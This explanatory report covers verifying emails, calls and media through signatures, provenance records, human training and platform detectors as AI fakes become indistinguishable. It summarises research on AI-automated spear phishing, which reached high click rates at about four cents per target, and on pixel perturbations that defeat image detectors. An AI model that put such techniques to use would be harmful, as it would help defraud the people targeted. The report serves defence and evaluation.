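# Verifying messages and media by protocol when people cannot recognise AI output

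## What a protocol can check when the content itself gives nothing away

Verifying an email, phone call, photograph or video means establishing that it is what it appears to be. People have mostly done this by content inspection, which means judging the words, sounds or pixels themselves. AI systems now produce text, voices, images and video that most people cannot reliably tell from the real thing, and engineers, companies and lawmakers have turned to protocols instead. A protocol is a fixed set of rules that machines follow. In a verification protocol, software checks something attached to a message, such as a signature, without judging what the message says. Email providers, phone companies, browser makers and camera manufacturers all use such protocols. These protocols differ a good deal in what they prove, and none of them proves that a message is true.

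### How quality stopped standing for origin

People could judge who had made something by how well it was made, but only while impostors found good work hard to produce. A bank could pay a proofreader, and a gang writing in a foreign language usually did not, so a misspelt email from "your bank" was probably fake. Faking a photograph took skill and hours of work, and imitating a familiar voice on the telephone was even harder.

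Economists have measured how a similar inference broke down in job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short coding jobs with a written proposal. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same website after it launched a tool that wrote letters in one click in April 2023. The correlation between a tailored letter and a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell which were which. Employers relied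 more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22%.

These employers were judging ability, not identity, so the parallel with fraud is loose, but their response is still instructive. They gave less weight to the text and more to a record that applicants could not write themselves. This helps established workers and hurts honest newcomers who have no record yet. Protocols can similarly disadvantage honest senders who have no signature.

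Official advice has been slow to stop treating visible mistakes as the way to spot a fraud. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) warns that AI tools correct human errors that might reveal a fraud, but also tells readers to look for distorted hands and unrealistic teeth. In Britain, Stop! Think Fraud's *How to spot a phishing email* still lists spelling and grammar mistakes, with a caveat, among the signs of phishing (emails that impersonate a trusted sender to get money or personal information). The University of Sussex's *Urgent* (2026), which passes on an alert about an AI-powered campaign against universities, contrasts that campaign with older emails full of obvious spelling errors. Mistakes are still a reason to suspect a message, but their absence is now very little evidence that it is genuine.

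The FBI notice also gives better advice, which is to agree on a secret word with your family, and to hang up and call the organisation back on a number you have looked up yourself. Both are small protocols that people can run by hand, and neither depends on how good the fake is.

### Who sent it, has anyone altered it, and is it true?

Where a message or image came from, whether it has been altered, and whether it is accurate are separate questions, though people often combine them into "is it real?" An anonymous letter can be accurate. A photograph from a known press agency can have half the scene cropped out. A company can publish a false statement under its own name, and every copy can arrive unaltered.

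*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. An investigator has to work hard to establish that the photograph is genuine, and doing so still doesn't show that the fragment came from an Iranian missile. Reporters at *The New York Times* asked weapons experts about the fragment's origin, which no mark on the image file could have established.

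Cryptography can show who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. Suppose a roofing firm emails a customer, Marta, asking her to pay into account 3317. She wants to know that the firm sent the request and that nobody changed the account number on the way.

1. The firm's software computes a hash, a short value that a fixed public rule derives from the message. Here the rule is to divide the account number by 33 and keep the remainder. Since 3317 = 33 × 100 + 17, the hash is 17.
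2. The firm holds a pair of keys. Its secret key is the number 7. Its public key, which anyone may know, is the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the software raises the hash to the 7th power and again keeps the remainder on division by 33. 17⁷ is 410,338,673, which leaves 8. The digital signature is 8, and it travels with the email.
3. Marta's software raises the signature to the 3rd power, using the public key: 8³ = 512 = 33 × 15 + 17. It gets 17, computes the hash of the message it received, also gets 17, and accepts.

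If a thief changes the account to 3318, the hash becomes 18 while the signature still yields 17, so the check fails. The thief would need the secret key to make a signature that yields 18.

This toy example is easy to break. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret 7, and account 3350 has the same hash as 3317. Real systems of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, and hash rules for which nobody knows how to find two messages with the same hash. The US cybersecurity agency CISA describes the same order of steps in its public guidance: hash the message, then transform the hash with the secret key. Signed photographs rely on different mathematics, but forging them is also computationally infeasible under standard assumptions, according to *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026).

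Marta still needs to know that the public key 3 and 33 belongs to the roofer, because a thief can also make a key pair and produce valid signatures with it. She can check this with a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a recognised certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a named domain, company or device. Marta's software comes with a list of authorities it accepts, which somebody has to maintain. It checks the authority's signature on the certificate and then the firm's signature on the email. *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), from C2PA, the coalition behind the main standard for signed media records, calls a record "valid" if its signature is intact and "trusted" if the signer is also on the coalition's list.

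After these checks, Marta knows that the holder of the roofer's key signed the request and that the account number has not changed since. She still does not know whether the bookkeeper typed the right number or whether the firm intends to mend her roof. A thief who registers a domain with a similar name can also get a valid certificate for it. The software will then correctly show the thief's domain, and Marta has to notice that the name is wrong.

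A signature identifies "who" only in a narrow sense. In an example from *Witnessd* (2026), Alice signs a document, which shows that she holds the key and stands behind the text, but a language model may have written it for her. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent for pictures, in which someone displays an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its files. The signature is valid and the camera did take the picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, therefore makes trust in signed content depend on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

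### Four strategies and who carries the burden

The verification burden consists of the work of checking and the loss when a check fails. The main strategies distribute it very differently.

Training leaves nearly all the burden of checking with the recipient. An employer may pay for the course, but the employee still has to judge every message, and a mistake costs the employee or the employer money. Schellmann and colleagues observe that audiences now have to judge credibility themselves, which was once largely the job of newsrooms and broadcasters, at a time when fakes are easy to make and slow to check.

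With platform filtering, a mailbox provider or social network uses software to inspect content for all its users. The user still bears most of the loss when a fake gets through. Filters also harm honest senders by blocking genuine messages, and where fakes are rare, they can block more genuine messages than fakes.

Sender and account authentication (checking who sent or signed something, without judging what it says) moves the work to organisations. The owner of a domain publishes its keys, a phone company signs its calls, or a website changes how its customers log in, and after that machines do the checking. If an organisation skips this work, the victim is typically a customer who pays an impostor, while the organisation suffers mainly in its reputation. If it makes an error in the set-up, its own mail may be rejected.

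Media provenance, the signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited, requires cooperation from the most parties. The camera or editing program has to sign the record, and every company that later handles the file has to leave it in place. One news organisation that Schellmann and colleagues describe had to persuade a supplier to stop its software stripping the records from incoming photographs. The organisation now keeps the records intact in-house but loses them at publication, because its publishing system does not support them. The people harmed are viewers deceived by a fake, the people it depicts, and photographers whose genuine but unsigned pictures nobody believes.

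Much of the work outside training falls to parties who lose little if they don't do it. A bank can add a check when a payment is made, which may still save the money after all earlier safeguards have failed.

### What a missing signature tells you

A valid signature from a known sender is easy to interpret. Most items that reach people have no signature, and the value of authentication and provenance to an ordinary recipient depends largely on how to interpret its absence. C2PA advises treating content with missing credentials "cautiously". The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, goes a little further. Its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) expresses the hope that missing credentials will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy.

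Whether that is reasonable depends on coverage, the share of genuine items that carry a valid signature. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are fake, and fakes never carry a valid signature. All 100 fakes are then in the unsigned pile, and the number of genuine items in that pile falls as coverage rises.

| Coverage | Genuine items without a signature | Chance that an unsigned item is fake |
|---|---|---|
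| 0.2% | 898 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 92% |

In general, if *p* is the share of all items that are fake and *c* is coverage,

P(fake, given unsigned) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Most of the gain comes as coverage nears 100%. Half coverage, which would be a major achievement for any new standard, raises the suspicion that an unsigned item is fake only from 10% to 18%. A missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by 1/(1 − *c*), where *c* is coverage, so going from 90% to 99% coverage strengthens the evidence by the same factor of ten as going from zero to 90%.

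The 0.2% figure comes from IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), which reports that 15 of 6,845 images sampled from news publishers in July 2026 carried a C2PA record. By the November crawl, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) put the share at 0.54% of 7,350 images. At that share, with *p* at 10%, a missing record raises the chance that a picture is fake from 10% to 10.05%. The counts also include records that fail validation, so true coverage may be lower. Being cautious about missing credentials would currently mean being cautious about more than 99% of news photographs, and Young and colleagues worry that legitimate media without provenance will be discredited in this way. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats the origin of media without credentials as unresolved, which is the better reading for now. Signing can still be worthwhile at low coverage because, as *The Generative AI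 Paradox* (2026) argues, it can raise confidence in the signed items without settling anything about the rest.

In the formula, "fake" means an item that passes for something it is not, so an AI image whose signed record declares it AI-made does not count. The result depends heavily on the starting share of fakes. If only 1% of items are fake, an unsigned item is 9% likely to be fake at 90% coverage and 50% likely at 99%. Coverage has to be measured where the item arrives, because a website may strip the signature from a photograph that was signed in the camera. It also has to be measured for the right class of items. A reporter working under a hostile government may deliberately carry a camera that does not sign, so the average for news photographs would be misleading for that reporter's pictures. By contrast, if one bank signs every email it sends, coverage for that bank is 100%, and an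 unsigned email in its name is certainly fake even if nobody else signs anything.

The most fragile assumption is that fakes never carry a valid signature. Attackers can steal a key, get a certificate for a lookalike name, or photograph a screen. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) adds attacks in which someone strips a record and attaches a new signed one with altered claims. Let *s* be the share of fakes that carry a signature the checker accepts. Then

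P(fake, given unsigned) = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)),

P(fake, given signed) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*c*).

Suppose 10% of items are fake, 90% of genuine items are signed, and attackers get signatures onto a fifth of their fakes. An unsigned item is then 47% likely to be fake and a signed one 2.4%, compared with 53% and zero if attackers could sign none, which is tolerable. If attackers could sign 90% of their fakes, the same share as for genuine items, any item would be 10% likely to be fake whether or not it was signed, so the signature would carry no information.

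Fraudulent signatures do much more harm when coverage is low. At 0.2% coverage, if attackers managed to sign one fake in a hundred, a signed item would be 36% likely to be fake, against 10% for an unsigned one, so a signature would be a reason for suspicion. At 90% coverage, the same success rate would leave a signed item about 0.1% likely to be fake. Careless certificate authorities and stolen keys are therefore most harmful when a standard is new, which is also when its backers are keenest to sign up members.

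## Training people to spot fakes

Employers and governments often respond to convincing fakes by training people. A course can teach people to judge content, for instance by looking for clumsy phrasing or misshapen hands. It can also teach a procedure, such as reporting a suspicious email or ringing a supplier before changing its bank details. Many courses do both, but researchers have mostly measured whether people become better judges. In some experiments people improved slightly, but they started from a low level, and most of the fakes were probably easier to spot than today's.

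### How well people do without training

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected from guessing. Newer studies give broadly similar figures, with some variation between media.

People are bad at recognising AI-generated text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants mistook OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute text conversation.

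People do slightly better with voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a study in which Barrington and colleagues (2025) played people voice clones made with a commercial system. Listeners correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. They also judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time, a mistake that someone impersonating a relative relies on. An accuracy of 60% is of limited use when most calls are genuine. Suppose a listener is right 60% of the time about both real and cloned voices, and 10 of her 1,000 calls are fake. She would catch 6 of the fakes and wrongly suspect 396 genuine callers.

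In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to sort real photographs from Midjourney pictures, 20 at a time. They got 54% right. Pavão deliberately picked difficult images, so the average picture online may be easier. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people scored near chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes later work in which people judged some AI faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than they did real faces.

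The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fakes combining video, audio and text appear easier to detect than text or audio alone, presumably because more can go wrong in them. But in a 2021 experiment cited in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, people could not reliably detect deepfake videos, and neither raising their awareness nor paying them for correct answers helped.

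In all these tests people judged alone. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where users post pictures and clips and debate whether they are real. Some posters already know the answer and send it privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours along with a score for what the commenters believed. Elmas compared the answers with the scores for 285 posts. The community was right about 72.3% of them, while answering "real" every time would have been right for 58%. Elmas's counts give an accuracy of 75% for videos and 72% for photographs, but with only 44 videos that difference means little. Elmas also cites a large online game by Roca and colleagues (2025), in which people playing alone judged images correctly 62% of the time. The two sets of images differ, so the gap between 62% and 72% is only a rough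 guide to what discussion adds.

The forum's commenters mistook real posts for AI more often than they mistook AI posts for real. They called 55 of 166 real posts AI-made and missed 24 of 119 AI-made ones. Over the year, the odds that they would misjudge a real post rose by about 16% a month. They also seemed to catch more of the AI posts, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. Their growing suspicion affects photographers whose genuine pictures look unusual.

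Part of the forum's success may also come from tracing items to their source, for instance with a reverse image search. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons relied on this kind of evidence, but it appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of discussions. The comparison is loose because the summaries come largely from a different set of posts. Elmas plausibly explains the difference by suggesting that a single commenter who finds the original can settle the question for everyone.

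Evidence is mixed on whether people's remaining ability to spot fakes is declining. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that Högemann and colleagues (2025) found people detected substantially fewer images from more advanced generators, and that participants in a large cross-country study often scored at or below chance on images, audio and text. Performance on Elmas's forum held steady over a year, though its members are enthusiasts. The generators that Wu and colleagues list as available in October 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, are newer than those in most published tests, so the published scores probably overstate how well people can spot current fakes. Practice might help people catch up, but Pavão saw only limited improvement when participants tried again.

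### What phishing training achieves

The best evidence on training comes from workplaces that send their own staff fake phishing emails. In embedded training, an employee who clicks a link in one lands on a page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this at UC San Diego Health in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and analysed eight monthly rounds of test emails, sent in 2023. Employees in four of the groups saw a lesson if they clicked. The lesson was either a static page of tips or an interactive exercise, and either generic or adapted to the email they had fallen for. The control group saw only an error page.

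On average, trained employees' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The effect was statistically significant (the odds of a click fell by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 14%), but the content of the email had a much larger effect. A fake Outlook password warning drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for a fake change to the vacation policy. After eight months, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

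One reason is that few employees got much training. Employees who did not click in a given month got no lesson, and those who did usually closed the page without finishing it. Employees completed only 24% of sessions, and 37% to 51% of sessions lasted zero seconds, depending on the type of lesson. By contrast, volunteers in one laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training, which may explain why laboratory results look so much better.

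Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than others in the interactive groups. The lesson may have caused this, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. But employees had to answer every question to finish an interactive lesson, so finishing one may have been a stronger sign of carefulness than scrolling to the end of a page.

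Training did worse in an earlier Swiss trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021). A logistics, finance and transport company sent eight test phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees were sent to a training page if they fell for one, and half were not. Those assigned to training clicked 3,593 times, or on roughly 6.1% of emails, compared with 3,087 times, or 5.2%, for the others. Reading the page was voluntary, so the result is weak evidence about courses that people have to complete. The page may have made some employees less careful, since 43% of the questionnaire respondents who remembered it said that seeing it had made them feel safe.

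In the same trial, warnings reduced clicks by about two thirds. The company put a one-line warning above the test emails of two thirds of the participants, chosen at random. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw a short warning and 1,289 for those who saw a detailed one. The effect may be smaller in daily use, because the company put these warnings only on its own test emails and some employees may have noticed this. Even so, the reduction was many times larger than any effect of training in either trial.

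Later trials have given the training page little support. In a smaller follow-up by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), trained staff improved slightly. But as Ho and colleagues point out, they did no better than staff who only received emails warning of consequences if they failed again. The benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists.

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at a US financial technology firm. Of 12,511 employees, about half watched videos and took a quiz, and nearly all the rest did interactive exercises as well. Each employee then received one test email. Trained employees clicked 10.5% of the time and untrained ones 9.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The title is stronger than the evidence, because the control group had only 462 people. The firm needed most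 staff to complete the training for compliance reasons. With a control group that small, the true effect could be anything from a drop of about 2 percentage points in the click rate to a rise of 3.5. That range includes the small benefit that Ho and colleagues measured.

Some studies are more favourable. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 organisations through a year of continuous training and report a positive effect. Falling click rates are hard to interpret unless an untrained group receives the same emails. At UC San Diego Health, for example, switching from the vacation email to the Outlook one would have cut the click rate by 29 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything.

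### One click among a thousand

Even a much better course would leave a large organisation exposed. Suppose each of 1,000 employees has a 0.5% chance of clicking on a phishing email, which is lower than for any email in the UC San Diego trial. The chance that one employee does not click is 0.995. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them clicks is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

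P(at least one click) = 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Even if a course halved each employee's chance of clicking to 0.25%, which no trial described here came close to doing, the chance of at least one click would still be 91.8%. To bring that down to 5%, each employee's chance would have to be about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

The true chance of at least one click is somewhat lower because employees are not really independent. They talk to each other, and the same email tends to fool similar people. Some clicks also do no harm. In the Swiss trial, employees entered a password or took another dangerous step after 73% of clicks. But the arithmetic still shows why a modest improvement in the average employee can matter so little to the employer. If one stolen password is enough for an attacker, the employer's risk depends on its least careful person on a bad day. Training helps more when the damage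 grows with the number of people fooled, as when each victim loses their own savings. In that case, cutting clicks from 10% to 8.3% prevents about a sixth of them.

### Personalised emails and synthetic faces

The test emails in these trials were mostly templates sent to many people. AI lets an attacker write a separate email for each target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built software that searched the web for information about a person, compiled a profile and wrote an email to suit it. They recruited 101 people around universities, randomly divided them into four groups and sent them emails.

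| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, checked by a person | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the AI's true click rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. The experiment therefore cannot show that AI equals human experts, but it does show that both got far more clicks than an ordinary phishing email. The rates would probably be lower in most workplaces, because participants had told the researchers their field of study and expected marketing emails, and the example emails offered them research work. The finding about time and cost is more robust. A person took about 34 minutes to research a target and write to them, while the software did it for roughly four cents.

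Participants who were suspicious most often cited the sender, because Heiding and colleagues had to send the emails from their own domain. The email's origin was the best remaining clue, and software can check that more reliably than a reader can.

Emails like these are hard to spot for the same reasons that some templates are. Rozema and Davis graded their templates using a scale from NIST, the US standards institute, based on how many visible errors an email has and how well it fits the recipient's work. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones. With AI, an attacker can remove the errors and improve the fit. The firm's training did seem to help with hard emails, but it also seemed to increase clicks on easy ones. This pattern depends on a small part of an already small control group, but it deserves a larger trial because AI reduces the effort needed to write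 hard emails.

Short lessons on synthetic faces have done better than phishing courses, at least in experiments. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray and colleagues (2025) spent five minutes teaching people about common rendering mistakes, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. People of ordinary ability then identified 51% of fake faces, compared with 31% for those without the lesson. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, identified 64% with the lesson and 41% without it. Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work Elmas summarises, found that accuracy improved whether people were taught about visual flaws, how the software makes faces, or both.

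Those are large gains for a few minutes' work, though the ordinary participants still missed about half of the fakes. A bigger problem is that both teams used faces from StyleGAN, a family of generators older than the diffusion models behind most current systems. Learning to spot StyleGAN's mistakes may not help with a generator that makes different ones. Wu and colleagues also describe tools that let a user correct part of an image in conversation while keeping the rest, so a forger who notices a flaw such as a sixth finger can ask the tool to fix it. Trainers would have to keep updating their lessons, and at some point there may be too few visible flaws left to teach.

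### Teaching people what to do

People who run training programmes can fairly reply that filters miss some malicious emails and staff have to deal with them. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its filter were 99.9% successful, roughly 15,000 malicious emails a month could still reach staff. Staff need to know what to do with these emails, and counting clicks is only one way to measure whether they do.

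Reporting is the best-documented alternative. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on test emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month study, and 68% of their reports were accurate. Because software sorted the reports first, the company's IT staff examined only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. In the last five months, reports of real phishing helped uncover 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails.

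When many people receive the same fake email, at least one is likely to report it, even if each person rarely does. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), staff at a US university reported only 5.6% of test emails. If 100 people receive the same email and each has that chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99.7%. One report can be enough for the security team to remove the email from everybody's inbox, if it comes in time. At the financial technology firm, the first report came before the first click for only 9 of 17 templates.

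Whether training increases reporting is less clear. In an early poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis said that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% in a sample of about 4,000. In the full trial, 9.9% of employees given interactive training reported the test email, compared with 8.9% of untrained employees, and the difference was not significant. Ho and colleagues did not measure reporting. In the Swiss trial, employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email went on to report more, so a prompt reply from the IT department may help more than another lesson.

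Hydari and colleagues provide some evidence that training should focus on what to do. They analysed 17 campaigns of test emails sent to 19,341 university staff between 2016 and 2020. After clicking and seeing the training page, employees were 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next test email, depending on how the analysis separates the effect of the click from their general carelessness. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails could largely remove this effect, while pages that marked up the warning signs in the email made it slightly worse. Every employee who clicked saw a page, so there was no untrained group. Each page was also paired with one particular email, so the effect of the page's design is hard to separate from that of the email. The result is only suggestive, but it fits the poor record of teaching people to recognise signs.

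Reporting still requires somebody to notice that something is wrong. When a hundred people receive the same email, only one of them has to notice. If an attacker pays four cents per employee to write each one a different email, each email may have only one reader, with no colleague to raise the alarm if that reader is fooled.

A call-back rule can avoid this problem, depending on its wording. "Call back if a request seems odd" still requires the employee to judge content. "Call the number in our records before any change of bank details" applies to every such request, including a flawless imitation like the video call used to defraud the engineering firm Arup. The employee only has to recognise that someone is asking to change bank details, which the attacker cannot hide. The large trials counted clicks and reports, so it is unclear how often trained staff would follow such a rule when someone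 who sounds like their boss tells them to hurry.

Outside work, this kind of rule may be the only check available. An ordinary phone can't show a grandmother whether the voice she hears is her grandson's. She can ask for the family's secret word, as the FBI advises, but only if she and her family agreed on one beforehand and she remembers to ask.

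## Platforms that filter and label on people's behalf

Mailbox providers and social networks can take over much of the work of judging messages by screening them with software first. This is still content inspection, at least in part, but a provider can compare millions of messages, far more than an employee could. It has worked very well for email. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. That percentage is the company's own, and its accuracy depends on Google knowing how many such messages it missed.

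### Why spam filters worked

Early spam filters mostly counted words. Suppose "refinance" appears in 4% of spam and 0.2% of genuine mail. Finding it in an email multiplies the odds that the email is spam by 4/0.2, or 20, and a filter can combine these ratios for many words. Spammers soon began misspelling such words or hiding them in images, so word counts alone would not have kept inboxes usable.

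Providers gained more from looking at how spam is sent. Few people respond to spam, so a spammer has to send huge numbers of messages, and a server that suddenly sends a million similar ones stands out regardless of their content. Providers also keep a reputation for each server and domain based on its past mail, and users add to this with the "report spam" button. As with reports inside a company, reports from a small share of recipients are enough for the provider to move the remaining copies out of other inboxes.

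AI makes an email's wording nearly useless to a filter, because a word that is as common in fraud as in genuine mail doesn't change the odds that a message is fraudulent. Detecting AI-written text would not help much either, since honest companies also draft emails with AI. Attackers can now make every copy different, which makes it harder to apply one user's report to the rest of a campaign. They may also need to send fewer emails. At the click rates in the spear-phishing experiment described earlier, 100 AI-written emails would get as many clicks as 450 ordinary ones.

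However well a scam email is written, a filter can check where it came from and the link, attachment or account number it usually carries. A domain registered yesterday is suspicious, for example. Domain reputation is only useful if spammers can't forge the domain, which is one reason Gmail now requires bulk senders to authenticate their mail. A hijacked account that sends one email to one person is hard to catch because the account has a good reputation and the volume is normal.

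Social networks have less information to judge by. Someone who fakes a photograph of a disaster may post it once, and thousands of ordinary users may then share it from accounts with clean records. The platform then has to rely on the picture itself.

### How detectors of AI content work

Developers train most detectors on genuine and AI-made items until the software can tell them apart. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes the main kinds of image detector. Some measure low-level traces, such as odd patterns in an image's frequencies or in the noise that a camera sensor would leave. Others use a large vision model to turn the image into a list of numbers, then classify those numbers. A third kind rebuilds the image with a generative model and measures how closely the copy matches the original, because the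 match tends to be closer for AI images than for photographs. Video detectors can also look for inconsistencies between frames.

Young and colleagues say audio is harder because a detector has to cope with many languages, accents, speaker ages and recording qualities, as well as compression. For text, the commercial tool GPTZero measures how surprising the word choices are and how much the surprise varies across the passage. Its competitors Pangram and Originality.ai train classifiers on human and AI writing.

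A detector trained this way learns whatever separates its two collections, which may be a quirk of particular generators. Hashmi and colleagues tested twenty image detectors against ten generators. Among the detectors available when each generator was released, the best accuracy fell from 99.5% for generators from 2022 to 76% for those from 2026. Guessing would score 50%. They also tested the detectors on 1,000 real images and 1,000 from generators absent from the training data. Seven of the twenty labelled nearly everything real, getting at least 96% of the real images right but less than 6% of the AI ones, as one would expect if the newer images lack the traces these detectors rely on.

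Better engineering may not solve this. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, a study of 2.6 million images, found that a detector's training data affected its performance on new images more than its design did. Developers can retrain a detector on a new generator's output only after they have obtained some of it.

Ordinary handling also damages the evidence detectors use. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* reports that basic changes such as JPEG compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail, can significantly reduce detectors' performance. Deliberate tampering can reduce it further. When Hashmi and colleagues altered each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a viewer to notice, all twenty detectors fell below 2% accuracy. This attack requires access to the detector's inner workings, which a platform can keep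 secret. Young and colleagues found that attacks without such access succeeded 41% of the time, but only 2% of the time after they trained the detector on attacked images.

### Results on fakes that people actually shared

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) showed that laboratory results could greatly overstate how well deepfake detectors work. It tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, gathered in 2024 from social media and from users of a detection service. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item, so guessing scores 50%. Compared with earlier tests, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 48% for audio, 45% for images and 50% for video, a fall that would reduce even a perfect score to the level of guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according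 to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), and human forensic analysts still beat them.

Detectors also do poorly on newer fakes. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as supposed evidence of news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, ten dedicated image detectors caught 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One of them had averaged 95% accuracy on eight older benchmarks but scored 61% on this one, with real and AI images weighted equally. The collection necessarily leaves out fakes that nobody has exposed, which may be even harder to detect.

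General-purpose AI models did better, catching 52% on average with 6% false alarms. The best, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% with 1.6% false alarms. Some of this advantage came from information outside the picture. The Chinese model Kimi K3's response to an image of the Hollywood sign on fire cited the fact that the sign had survived the wildfire. When Yu and colleagues cropped images to remove the surrounding post, including captions and watermarks, Gemini's detection rate on them fell from 78% to 60%. Using such information is closer to fact-checking than to forensics, and it will help least with a plausible picture of an event that nobody has reported yet.

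Video results are worse. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 16,056 clips of wars, disasters and other crises and compared them with 1,830 real ones. Seven conventional detectors averaged AUCs of 44% to 57%, depending on the generator, though they had scored 68% to 99% on older public data. When the team simulated the effects of reposting on the videos, the share of fakes caught by AI models trained for the task fell from 46% to 1.4%.

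Text detectors have done much better, at least on long passages. In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as AI, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught nearly all the AI text written from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% of it when the AI had imitated a particular author, and about a quarter or more when it had imitated scientific writing. The passages were about 500 words long. Chicago Booth's *Digital inkpot* reports that commercial tools lose accuracy below 50 words, and many scam text messages are shorter than that.

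### What a flag is worth when fakes are rare

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 videos, of which 1% are fake. Its detector, which is far better overall than any in Yu and colleagues' test, catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes but also 495 of the 9,900 genuine videos, so only 16% of the 590 flagged videos are fake.

If *p* is the share of items that are fake, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

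P(fake, given flagged) = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

| Detector | Fakes flagged, of 100 | Genuine items flagged, of 9,900 | Chance that a flagged item is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Average of ten image detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 28 | 1,148 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 60 | 155 | 28% |
| Assumed: 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 10 | 91% |

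Gemini misses far more fakes than the assumed detector in the top row, but its flags are more often correct because it raises fewer false alarms. For about nine in ten flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to be near one in a thousand.

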